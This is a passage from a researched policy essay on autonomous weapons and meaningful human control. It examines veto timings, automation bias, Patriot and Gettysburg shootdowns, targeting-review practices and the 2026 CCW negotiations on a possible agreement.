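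The Hawley report counts 11 Patriot engagements of supposed ballistic missiles in the war, including these two shootdowns. Patriot was therefore wrong in 18% of its engagements, but it shot down only two friendly aircraft in 41,000 coalition flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, credited the system with eight successful interceptions and a probable ninth. It criticised the system's "largely automatic" operating protocol, which suited heavy missile attacks better than conditions in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. It recommended giving operators more control.

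After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

Neither shootdown involved civilians, so the incidents give no direct evidence about how well operators recognise civilians in time. But they show that a minute to veto an attack can be useless when the operator has no independent information and has been taught to trust the display. They are weaker evidence that people are too slow to supervise machines, although writers often cite them for that claim.

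### Boredom and panic

The Army asked Hawley to look into the 2003 shootdowns after a general emailed his laboratory asking how crews could be vigilant at the right moment. The general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Mackworth found that people watching for rare signals miss more of them as the watch goes on. A Patriot operator also has to work out what is happening in the sky before deciding whether to intervene, which takes longer if the operator has been watching the system rather than running it.

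Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He would train operators on difficult cases where the machine is wrong, so that they learn when to trust it. The Army now teaches crews to question the system's classifications, but he says that similar incidents still occurred in later tests, especially when events did not follow the script. He does not oppose automation, because if dozens of ballistic missiles arrive together, an operator who insists on checking each one may let some through.

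Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, measured this kind of overload with Stephanie Guerlain in 2007. They had 42 US Navy personnel supervise simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to urgent new targets. Each person handled 8, 12 or 16 missiles. Those with 16 did markedly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance drops sharply once operators are busy more than about 70% of the time.

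The same limit could apply to vetoes. If an operator needs four seconds to check each announced attack and a new one arrives every five seconds, they are busy 80% of the time. The window might be long enough to veto any single attack, but the operator has to divide their attention among all of them.

### People who choose the wrong target

Requiring a human decision to fire does not always protect friendly aircraft. On 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in the Red Sea while Houthi forces in Yemen were attacking its group of ships with drones and missiles. The ship's crew had mistaken the jet for a cruise missile. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, an account of the Navy's investigation, reports that the captain decided to fire. The jet's two crew members ejected before the ship's missile hit.

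The Gettysburg then fired at a second F/A-18, which was about a minute behind the first. That missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet. The ship's IFF equipment was faulty, and the people on watch did not know it. Investigators found that people had called for a ceasefire, but others had ignored the calls or not heard them. A veto works only if it reaches whoever controls the weapon, which may not happen in a noisy control room during an attack.

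Air-defence crews have made similar mistakes with civilian airliners. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts examine three such cases alongside the Patriot shootdowns in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). In July 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's computer had correctly shown the airliner climbing while crew members reported it descending towards them.

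In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran and killed 176 people. An Iranian general said the operator had failed to reach his superiors and had ten seconds to decide. That figure comes from the force responsible, which had an interest in making the decision look rushed. The people at the controls chose to attack both here and on the Vincennes, where the computer had better information than the crew. Requiring human approval therefore did not save the passengers in either case.

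### How long it takes to take over

Research on self-driving cars provides the largest body of evidence on how quickly people can intervene after watching a machine. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies in which drivers had to take back control of an automated car. The average take-over time across the experiments was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for individual conditions ranged from about 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds.

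Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a take-over in the experiment, and when the car alerted them with a sound or vibration instead of only a light. They took longer if they were holding a phone or doing something else that took their eyes off the road. A weapon's designer could apply much of this by using an audible alarm, giving operators regular practice and keeping other tasks off their screens.

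A veto would probably take longer than the 2.7-second average. That figure covers only the time until the driver starts to act, and a driver who grabs the wheel in two seconds may still steer badly. The car's alarm also warns the driver that the automation can't handle the situation. A weapon operator who is notified of an attack gets no hint that anything is wrong, and has to find the mistake unaided.

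### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and stop looking for evidence against it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people perform a simulated flying task with or without a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and sometimes followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Cummings (2004) argued that time pressure can make the bias worse.

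In a more recent experiment, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a person or a computer. People with the least knowledge of AI tended to distrust the computer slightly, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and those with more knowledge came closer to trusting it the right amount. If this applies to soldiers, a short introductory course on a system could make its operators more likely to trust it too much.

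*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would change a decision to kill because a robot disagreed. In the first experiment, 135 participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. Each participant completed 12 rounds.

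When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58.3% of cases and reversed their decision about firing in 61.9%. When it agreed, they almost never changed their answer. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but only 53.8% were right after the robot disagreed.

Participants did show some judgement, as they were more likely to change wrong answers than right ones. If they had changed 58.3% of their answers without regard to which were right, their accuracy would have fallen to about 46%. They were also less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, and those who were more confident in their first answer were more likely to keep it.

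Participants could look at the photograph for as long as they wanted, so they were under no time pressure when they gave way to the robot. But looking longer could not have helped them much, because the photograph no longer showed the symbol and they had to rely on memory. When people are unsure what they saw and do not know that an adviser is guessing, changing their minds is not obviously foolish. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend the task to copy real military procedures. A drone operator who can zoom in on a courtyard can check the machine in a way these participants could not.

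*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study published in 2025, is more reassuring. Participants considered military dilemmas with advice from a robot or a person. Many of those advised by the robot questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none described following its advice blindly. However, people often cannot tell how much a recommendation has influenced them. The dilemmas also concerned right and wrong, whereas Holbrook's participants had to decide a matter of fact, and people may trust a computer to recognise an enemy while distrusting its ethics. When an operator has to decide late whether to cancel an attack, the factual question usually comes first. An operator who accepts that the figure beside the truck is a fighter will not ask whether the harm to a civilian would be excessive.

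### Twenty seconds for each target

With decision-support systems, a person has to approve each attack, and often there is no incoming missile that requires a quick decision. Commanders largely determine how much time each reviewer has by deciding how many recommendations that person must review.

In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into an Israeli system called Lavender. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers interviewed for it said that early in the war in Gaza the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, reviewed dozens a day, and added nothing except a stamp of approval. The check mainly confirmed that the person was a man. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

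The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without the army's records, and both accounts could be partly true. The 20-second figure comes from one anonymous officer and may not describe others' work. The army's reply concerned what its rules require, but officers can fall short of those rules when they have a long list to get through.

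An army with 37,000 names to review might be tempted to hurry. At 20 seconds per name, the review takes about 206 hours, or roughly one day for 20 people working ten hours a day. The same team would need about three months if they spent half an hour on each name.

Twenty seconds is far longer than a person needs to recognise a face or press a button, and longer than some of the veto windows for defensive guns. What the officer checks matters more than how long the check takes. Confirming that a target is male would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male aid worker whose phone once belonged to a militant. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it would be wrongly marked.

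This review was also separate from the duty to call off an attack. It concerned whether a person belonged on a target list, and the strike might come days later. Abraham's sources described cases in which the army received an alert that a target had gone home, bombed the house some time later without checking whether he was still there, and killed a family while he was elsewhere. A second check just before the strike might have prevented such deaths, however long the first review had taken.

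Much less is known about review times in the 2026 operations. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, cites reports that US forces used Anthropic's Claude model within the Maven Smart System, a Pentagon targeting platform, during the war with Iran. Together, the two reportedly let US forces strike targets at a pace that people alone could not have sustained. In March 2026 a group of senators asked the Pentagon about civilian casualties in Iran, including those from the bombing of a school.

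ARI says it is unclear whether analysts had the capacity to assess the machine's recommendations properly. It does not say how long they spent on each one, which would have helped its case for a minimum review time. A fast pace alone does not prove that reviews were short, since the Pentagon could have assigned more people to them.

### A five-second minimum

In April 2026 ARI proposed that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. The proposal exempts defensive systems that must act without delay. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* gives as examples systems that protect tanks from rockets, guns that shoot down mortar rounds, and other systems that intercept incoming weapons.

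ARI derives the number mainly from research on drivers. It says that people need at least about three seconds to build even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that they gain little after seven. It cites Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), who showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and asked them to reconstruct the other cars' positions and speeds.

That experiment gives only weak support for five seconds, a duration it did not test. People's memory of the cars' positions improved until between 7 and 12 seconds, and their estimates of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed to judge how an object was moving, so the 20-second figure is probably more relevant to them.

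ARI's other evidence has similar problems. It takes an upper limit of ten seconds from a Canadian study of soldiers telling friend from foe, but the study reports that identification got worse when position reports were ten seconds out of date. This doesn't support a limit on the length of a pause, because the information can be kept current during the pause. ARI also cites Hawley for the claim that the operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds, but Hawley's report contains no such figure, and the Ministry of Defence found that the crew had about a minute.

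The two ten-second claims also undermine the proposal. ARI argues that operators cannot assess and override a recommendation in ten seconds or less, yet it proposes giving them five. It calls five seconds a minimum and says that operators also need training, clear displays and a willingness to question the machine. It accepts that five seconds might not have saved the Tornado.

Whether five seconds is enough depends on what the operator has to do. If they take 1.5 seconds to notice an unexpected announcement and move a hand, like a surprised driver, and another 2.5 seconds to read a ten-word message, they have one second left to consider whether the machine might be wrong. With the 1.2-second satellite delay used earlier, they would have no time left. Five seconds may be enough to stop an obvious mistake, such as an attack on a vehicle the operator already knows is an ambulance, but it is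 too short to investigate a doubtful case.

An operator has more time to call off an attack if the weapon can still be diverted after launch. In the earlier example of a 20-second flight, the remote operator could act until about 3 seconds before impact, so a five-second pause before launch would bring the total to about 22 seconds. With an artillery shell, the operator would have only the five-second pause, which would not protect a civilian who walked up to the target after the shell was fired.

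The proposed law would also have to specify what happens if the operator does nothing within the five seconds. ARI wants weapons to wait for human approval by default, which would protect people whenever the operator ran out of time. A rule that required only a delay would let a weapon fire five seconds after announcing its attack unless the operator vetoed it.

The exemption may be the proposal's largest weakness. It makes sense for a gun defending a ship, because an incoming missile at 300 metres a second covers 1.5 kilometres in five seconds. But the Patriot system classified both the Tornado and the F/A-18 track as incoming missiles, and the Gettysburg's crew also thought they were firing at one. An exemption for systems that intercept incoming weapons would probably have covered all three shootdowns, including the two on which ARI bases much of its argument, and the machine's misclassification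 would also have removed the time for a person to correct it.

Congress could narrow the exemption to systems, such as those on tanks, that protect a small area and cannot easily hit an aircraft full of people. For longer-range systems, it could require a pause whenever the predicted time to impact allows one. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, so even a 20-second pause would have left them time to fire in self-defence, and the computer might have corrected itself in the meantime.

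ARI's second proposal is meant to give operators reasons to doubt a system when they should. Before buying an AI system, the Pentagon would have to obtain a document listing the data used to train it, the conditions in which it works badly and the ways it is known to fail. If the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had known that the system could mistake a descending aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, they would have had a reason to use more of the minute they had to decide.

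## What the timings imply for meaningful human control

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to fire, so people formally controlled the weapon. Campaigners adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" to exclude such nominal control. More than a decade later, governments still disagree about what the phrase requires when a weapon acts too fast for anyone to stop it.

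### What the phrase has meant

Article 36, a small British organisation named after the Protocol's rule on reviewing new weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in April 2013. British officials had promised that weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 replied that the promise was of little value until the government explained what kind of control it meant, and asked for meaningful human control over every individual attack. That November it listed three requirements: the people responsible for an attack need enough information about the target and its surroundings, a person must take a deliberate step to start the attack, and someone must be accountable for the result.

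Nothing on that list concerns stopping an attack. In 2016 Richard Moyes, one of the organisation's founders, included the potential for people to intervene in time among the key elements of control, but he did not say how much time they need. In the earlier example, nobody could save a person who appeared in the last 2.45 seconds before impact, because the weapon could not turn fast enough. Whether a guided bomb meets the standard therefore depends on how much time people must have. No guided bomb meets it if control means being able to prevent every late death, but even a bomb whose crew can act only in the first second meets it if control means being able to divert the weapon at some point in its flight.

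In 2015, the American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre defined meaningful human control without requiring real-time intervention. Their definition requires people to make informed, conscious decisions, to know enough about the target and the weapon to judge whether the attack is lawful, and to have a tested weapon and proper training. They worried that a stricter definition would condemn weapons that armies have used for centuries, since an archer or a gunner rarely knows everything happening where the shot lands.

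Noel Sharkey, by contrast, regards time as central. He ranks control in five levels, from a person who deliberates about a target before any attack to a machine that attacks without human involvement. At the fourth level, the machine selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack. Sharkey rejects this because a short veto period leaves no time to doubt the machine's choice and encourages people to go along with it.

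In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed that a system is under meaningful human control if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons, and if at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it. This definition does not require anyone to be watching. An attentive supervisor with a two-second veto might not be enough to satisfy it, but a missile that reliably broke off when a pedestrian approached could qualify even if no person could have reacted in time.

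These definitions differ on whether control must exist during the attack or can be exercised entirely beforehand. The timings show that real-time control becomes impossible at some point in almost any attack, so any workable standard has to rely partly on earlier decisions. They do not settle whether earlier decisions alone are enough.

### When nobody can intervene in time

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The shootdowns of 2003 are a good argument for this position. If a supervisor who has no time to intervene, or no reason to doubt the machine, counts as control, a government can satisfy a rule requiring human control by putting someone in front of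 a screen. A ban removes that temptation, but it also has to address guns that defend warships, which may allow only a few seconds for a veto and which few governments would give up.

The ICRC would permit some autonomous weapons, but under limits so strict that people would seldom need to intervene late. It wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. For the rest, it would limit the duration, area and scale of each operation, allow their use only where no civilians are present, and restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

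This last restriction exists because such objects remain lawful targets for longer. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying ordinary passengers. A commander who activated a weapon against the bus in the morning could be killing commuters by the afternoon, whereas a radar would still be a military object. The restriction does not protect a child standing beside the radar, so the limit on civilian presence is also necessary.

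These proposals have some basis in current military practice. The ICRC reports that most autonomous weapons now operate where civilians are absent or kept out, and that nearly all have a human supervisor who can intervene. It worries that armed forces are loosening these constraints as they develop swarms and loitering munitions.

Schmitt and Thurnher accept human judgement exercised before activation as enough. They argue that a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers can still be lawful against a tank formation in a remote desert, or against warships far from shipping routes. A commander who studies an empty desert for a week before activating a weapon has arguably exercised more judgement than a soldier who fires after half a second. The law has never required attackers to watch every weapon until it lands. But this approach depends on how accurately the commander predicts whether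 civilians will appear.

Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, would compare the results of human and machine decisions. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that critics measure machines against an imaginary soldier who perceives accurately, reasons calmly and acts accordingly. Real soldiers are tired, frightened, angry and biased, and he expects machines eventually to comply with the laws of war better than people do. The Kabul strike team overlooked a child on their screens, which fits his description of real soldiers.

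If a machine did spare more civilians, insisting on a human veto for its own sake would lead to more civilian deaths, and anyone who defends the veto would have to explain what justifies them. However, Heller's conclusion is a prediction that the public test results for small detectors don't yet support. A poor human record also doesn't show that people should leave the task to the machine, because in the earlier example an operator and a detector together caught more late arrivals than either did alone, as long as the operator kept watching.

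Article 57 gives some support to both Heller and his opponents, because it tells attackers to choose means and methods that minimise harm to civilians but does not say whether a person or a computer must spare them. On the ICRC's reading, an attacker whose autonomous weapon strikes too fast for anyone to intervene cannot use that speed as an excuse. If the attacker could feasibly have used another weapon that would have let a person step in and reduce the harm, the law may require that choice. Schmitt and Thurnher come close to agreeing, since they hold that an attacker may not use an autonomous weapon if another available system would achieve the same military result with less harm to civilians.

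Much of the disagreement is therefore about facts. Suppose a commander can attack the truck with a laser-guided bomb that its crew can divert, or with an autonomous weapon that nobody can stop. If the crew would save more people, the ICRC and Schmitt and Thurnher would all favour the bomb unless it put the aircraft at serious risk. If the autonomous weapon's detector would save more, the same rule favours that weapon, but the ICRC would still object because it thinks only people may determine whether an attack is lawful.

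### Shells that nobody can recall

A weapon is not unlawful just because nobody can recall it after launch. Artillery is lawful, though gunners cannot recall a shell. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies only where someone can still do so, and no treaty requires every weapon to have an abort control. The law does forbid weapons that attackers cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit.

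A gunner chooses where a shell will land and knows that it will get there within about a minute, but someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know where or when it will strike. The ICRC therefore asks commanders to account for foreseeable changes before the strike. It recognises that they can do this only if strict limits keep down the number of possible outcomes.

The argument depends partly on when an attack begins. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree, but argues that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates the weapon. If so, when a Harpy circles for nine hours before striking, the attack lasts nine hours and the duty to call it off applies throughout. If the attack began only when the weapon's sensors found a target, the checks required before an attack would have to happen when no person was making a decision.

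A simple calculation shows how quickly a commander's last look at the target goes out of date. Suppose people walk up to the target at an average rate *r*, independently of one another, and each stays for a time *s*. The commander sees that nobody is there, and the weapon strikes after a time *t*. The chance that at least one person is present at impact is

P = 1 − e^(−rt) if *t* is shorter than *s*, and

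P = 1 − e^(−rs) if *t* is longer,

where *e* is about 2.718. The chance stops rising once *t* reaches *s*, because from then on people leave as often as they arrive. The table assumes that everyone stays for five minutes.

| Time from last look to impact | Busy road (6 arrivals an hour) | Remote track (1 arrival a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds (a falling bomb) | 4.1% | 0.03% |
| 55 seconds (a shell) | 8.8% | 0.06% |
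| 2 minutes | 18% | 0.14% |
| 5 minutes to 9 hours | 39% | 0.35% |

On the busy road, looking before firing a shell cuts the risk to passers-by from 39% to 8.8%. Looking first does not reduce this risk for a weapon that strikes an hour later. Shortening that weapon's mission from nine hours to one would not help either, but moving it from the road to the track would cut the risk more than a hundredfold.

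In practice, people arrive in groups and at particular hours. Refugees may camp beside the target overnight, or a market may open at dawn. They stay for hours, so a shorter mission does reduce the risk to them. It also limits how many times the weapon can strike. But for pedestrians and motorcyclists, who surprise crews in the last seconds, most of the protection comes from the limit on civilian presence. This supports Schmitt and Thurnher's point about deserts as much as it supports the ICRC's restrictions. They differ over whether a treaty should forbid using the weapon on a busy road or leave commanders to judge case by case.

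Governments have long based their rules for weapons that nobody can recall on how long those weapons stay dangerous. A 1907 convention on naval mines, which the ICRC cites as a precedent, requires drifting mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. A 1996 protocol imposed fencing, monitoring and time limits on land mines, but most states found this insufficient for anti-personnel mines and banned them in 1997. An autonomous weapon that circles for hours stays dangerous for longer than a shell, which is dangerous for less than a minute after firing, but not as long as a mine, which can be dangerous for decades. This helps explain why comparisons with older weapons have persuaded neither side of the debate.

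The ICRC holds that people can assess the lawfulness of an autonomous strike only before activation, yet it also wants them to be able to monitor the weapon and intervene. These apparently inconsistent positions are compatible if supervision is a second chance to protect civilians and does not excuse a careless activation. The ICRC considers neither advance instructions nor a self-deactivation mechanism a sufficient precaution by itself.

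### Giving people the slow tasks

Designers can give people the judgements that need time and let a computer handle the last few seconds. People can decide which area a weapon may attack, how much civilian harm would be excessive and whether the intelligence is sound, since these decisions can take hours without making the weapon less effective. With a gun that defends a ship, for example, people decide when to switch on automatic fire and which directions to exclude, and the machine times the shots.

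People also need enough time for each decision when they supervise several weapons at once. Suppose one operator oversees *n* weapons, each weapon announces an attack every *T* seconds on average, and a proper check takes *c* seconds. The chance that another weapon will announce an attack during a check is

1 − e^(−(n − 1)c/T).

If a check takes 30 seconds and each weapon announces an attack every five minutes, the chance that another weapon announces an attack during a check is about 10% with two weapons, 26% with four and 45% with seven. If the veto window is also 30 seconds, the operator cannot properly check that second attack. Seven weapons would keep the operator busy 70% of the time, the level at which performance dropped sharply in Cummings and Guerlain's missile experiment. Even well below that level, the operator would often face two decisions at once.

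A loitering munition can keep circling until the operator is free, so its designer can make it wait for approval before it attacks. A busy operator then delays the attack instead of missing the chance to veto it. Some targets will escape during the delay, and the design is no use against an incoming missile.

Commanders can also decide in advance what the weapon should do when there is no time to ask them, for example if someone comes near the target, if the weapon loses contact or if it finds more targets than expected. A rule such as "break off if anyone comes within 50 metres" gives the commander real control only if they know how often the detector misses people, and so how often the weapon will fail to break off.

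An instruction can also be set to expire, so that the weapon disarms itself unless a person rechecks the target area and renews permission, for example every ten minutes. On the busy road in the table, that interval would add little protection for passers-by. The operator would have to renew permission about once a minute, which is much the same job as a drone pilot's. On the remote track, hourly renewals could still let the operator notice a refugee camp or a change in the front line. An enemy could also disarm the weapon by jamming the radio link, so armed forces would probably resist this design where they most want autonomy.

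### "And/or"

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted possible elements of a new agreement. The draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", without using the word "meaningful", and lists measures that states should take to ensure it.

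Under one of these measures, states should ensure that the weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" have built-in mechanisms that destroy, deactivate or neutralise them. Because of the "or", a state could follow this recommendation with a weapon that no person can switch off, as long as it switches itself off at some point.

The wording is loose in other ways. As written, "in a timely manner" applies to deactivation from outside but not to self-deactivation. Self-destruct periods can be long; the 1996 mines protocol allows up to 30 days for mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery. The self-deactivation mechanism also doesn't have to react to civilians, so a simple timer would do. Switching off a launcher does not stop a missile it has already fired. A weapon could therefore meet the recommendation without giving anyone a way to save a person who walks up to the target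 five seconds before impact.

There is a reasonable case for allowing a self-destruct device as the alternative, because commands may not reach a weapon that is underwater or in a jammed area, and the device is better than nothing. But the ICRC treats human intervention as the normal requirement. It accepts a self-destruct mechanism instead only for weapons that people cannot reach, and those weapons must also have a backup that deactivates them. The December draft gives the two options equal standing.

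Under other parts of the GGE on LAWS draft, a human must assess the legal obligations, and the people responsible must be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting targets, duration, area and the number of attacks. The draft also prohibits any use in which attackers cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires. A machine could therefore take over the job of stopping an attack, but a human would still have to judge the attack beforehand. This is close to Schmitt and Thurnher's position, although much of the draft's list consists of things that states "should" do.

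### What survived in September 2026

By July 2026 the chair had removed the restriction to military targets, which the ICRC wanted to restore in a stricter form. The section on human control still included measures for stopping the weapon. On 1 September Bonnie Docherty, speaking for Human Rights Watch, urged governments to keep four parts of that section, including the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026).

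The chair circulated a revised draft two days later. According to the automatic transcript in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Switzerland called it a "minimum substantive basis" and Austria said much the same. Japan, Australia and South Korea were broadly content, the transcript shows. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September.

Human Rights Watch describes the final text as "significantly watered down" and blames several states, including Russia and the United States. The text affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, but it no longer mentions ethics, the design and development of weapons, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Omitting predictability and reliability from the text weakens the case for relying on earlier human judgement, because a commander who cannot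 intervene has to know in advance how the weapon will behave.

The word order also changed, from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Read on its own, the new phrase might allow control by something other than a person. According to a UN transcript, Greece told the group that it preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

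It is less certain whether the "and/or" survived. Human Rights Watch does not list the deactivation clause among the deletions, which suggests that some version of it survived, but does not list it among the parts that remained either. These accounts do not establish whether the text still lets a self-deactivation mechanism replace a person. The authoritative wording is in the final report, which UNODA (2026) lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

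According to the automatic UN transcript, Türkiye's delegate said shortly before the adoption that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. The delegate added that a weapon may act autonomously within limits a person has already authorised, for example to navigate or protect itself. Türkiye makes and exports armed drones and has not joined Additional Protocol I, so it has reasons to read the text narrowly.

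Türkiye's reading is plausible on constant control, though. The December draft never required someone to steer or watch the weapon at all times, and even the ICRC does not ask for that. But Türkiye does not address in its statement the more important question of whether a person must be able to stop the weapon when stopping it would help.

Russia would leave the forms and methods of control to each state. Later in September it told a preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, according to the transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria said at the same meeting that humans must always remain in control and that different national interpretations could undermine the law. Both had accepted the experts' text, which shows how much states can disagree about control even when they accept the same wording.

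### American policy

The United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government argued that this standard depends on whether the weapon carries out its commander's intentions and does not require manual control. A person can therefore satisfy the policy by making an informed decision before launch.

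The directive permits autonomous weapons, but most new types need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The Pentagon exempts certain supervised weapons, including those that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. It defines a supervised weapon as one that lets an operator end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Whether a weapon meets this definition depends on how quickly an operator can stop it, but the directive sets no time limit and does not define "unacceptable". Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days.

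American policy thus combines two of the rival answers. It treats earlier judgement as enough in principle and calls for a usable veto in supervised weapons. The Patriot shootdowns show that operators may not use a veto even when they are able to.

### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's member states met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the experts' report. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The CCW works by consensus, so a single objection could have blocked the proposal.

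Early on 21 November the conference settled on a compromise. Governments will "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028 (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*). The experts may also recommend whether it should become a binding protocol (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not ordered negotiations on one.

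The experts now have a mandate to develop an instrument, not just hold another round of discussion, so they have a chance to replace "and/or" with a rule about which weapons a person must be able to stop, and how late in the attack. But the states that resisted binding rules in November can also block a stricter text in 2028.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument, according to the ICRC's statement in A News. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines left the CCW in the 1990s for the same reason and agreed the 1997 treaty among themselves. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons reached this way might also not bind several of the countries that develop them.
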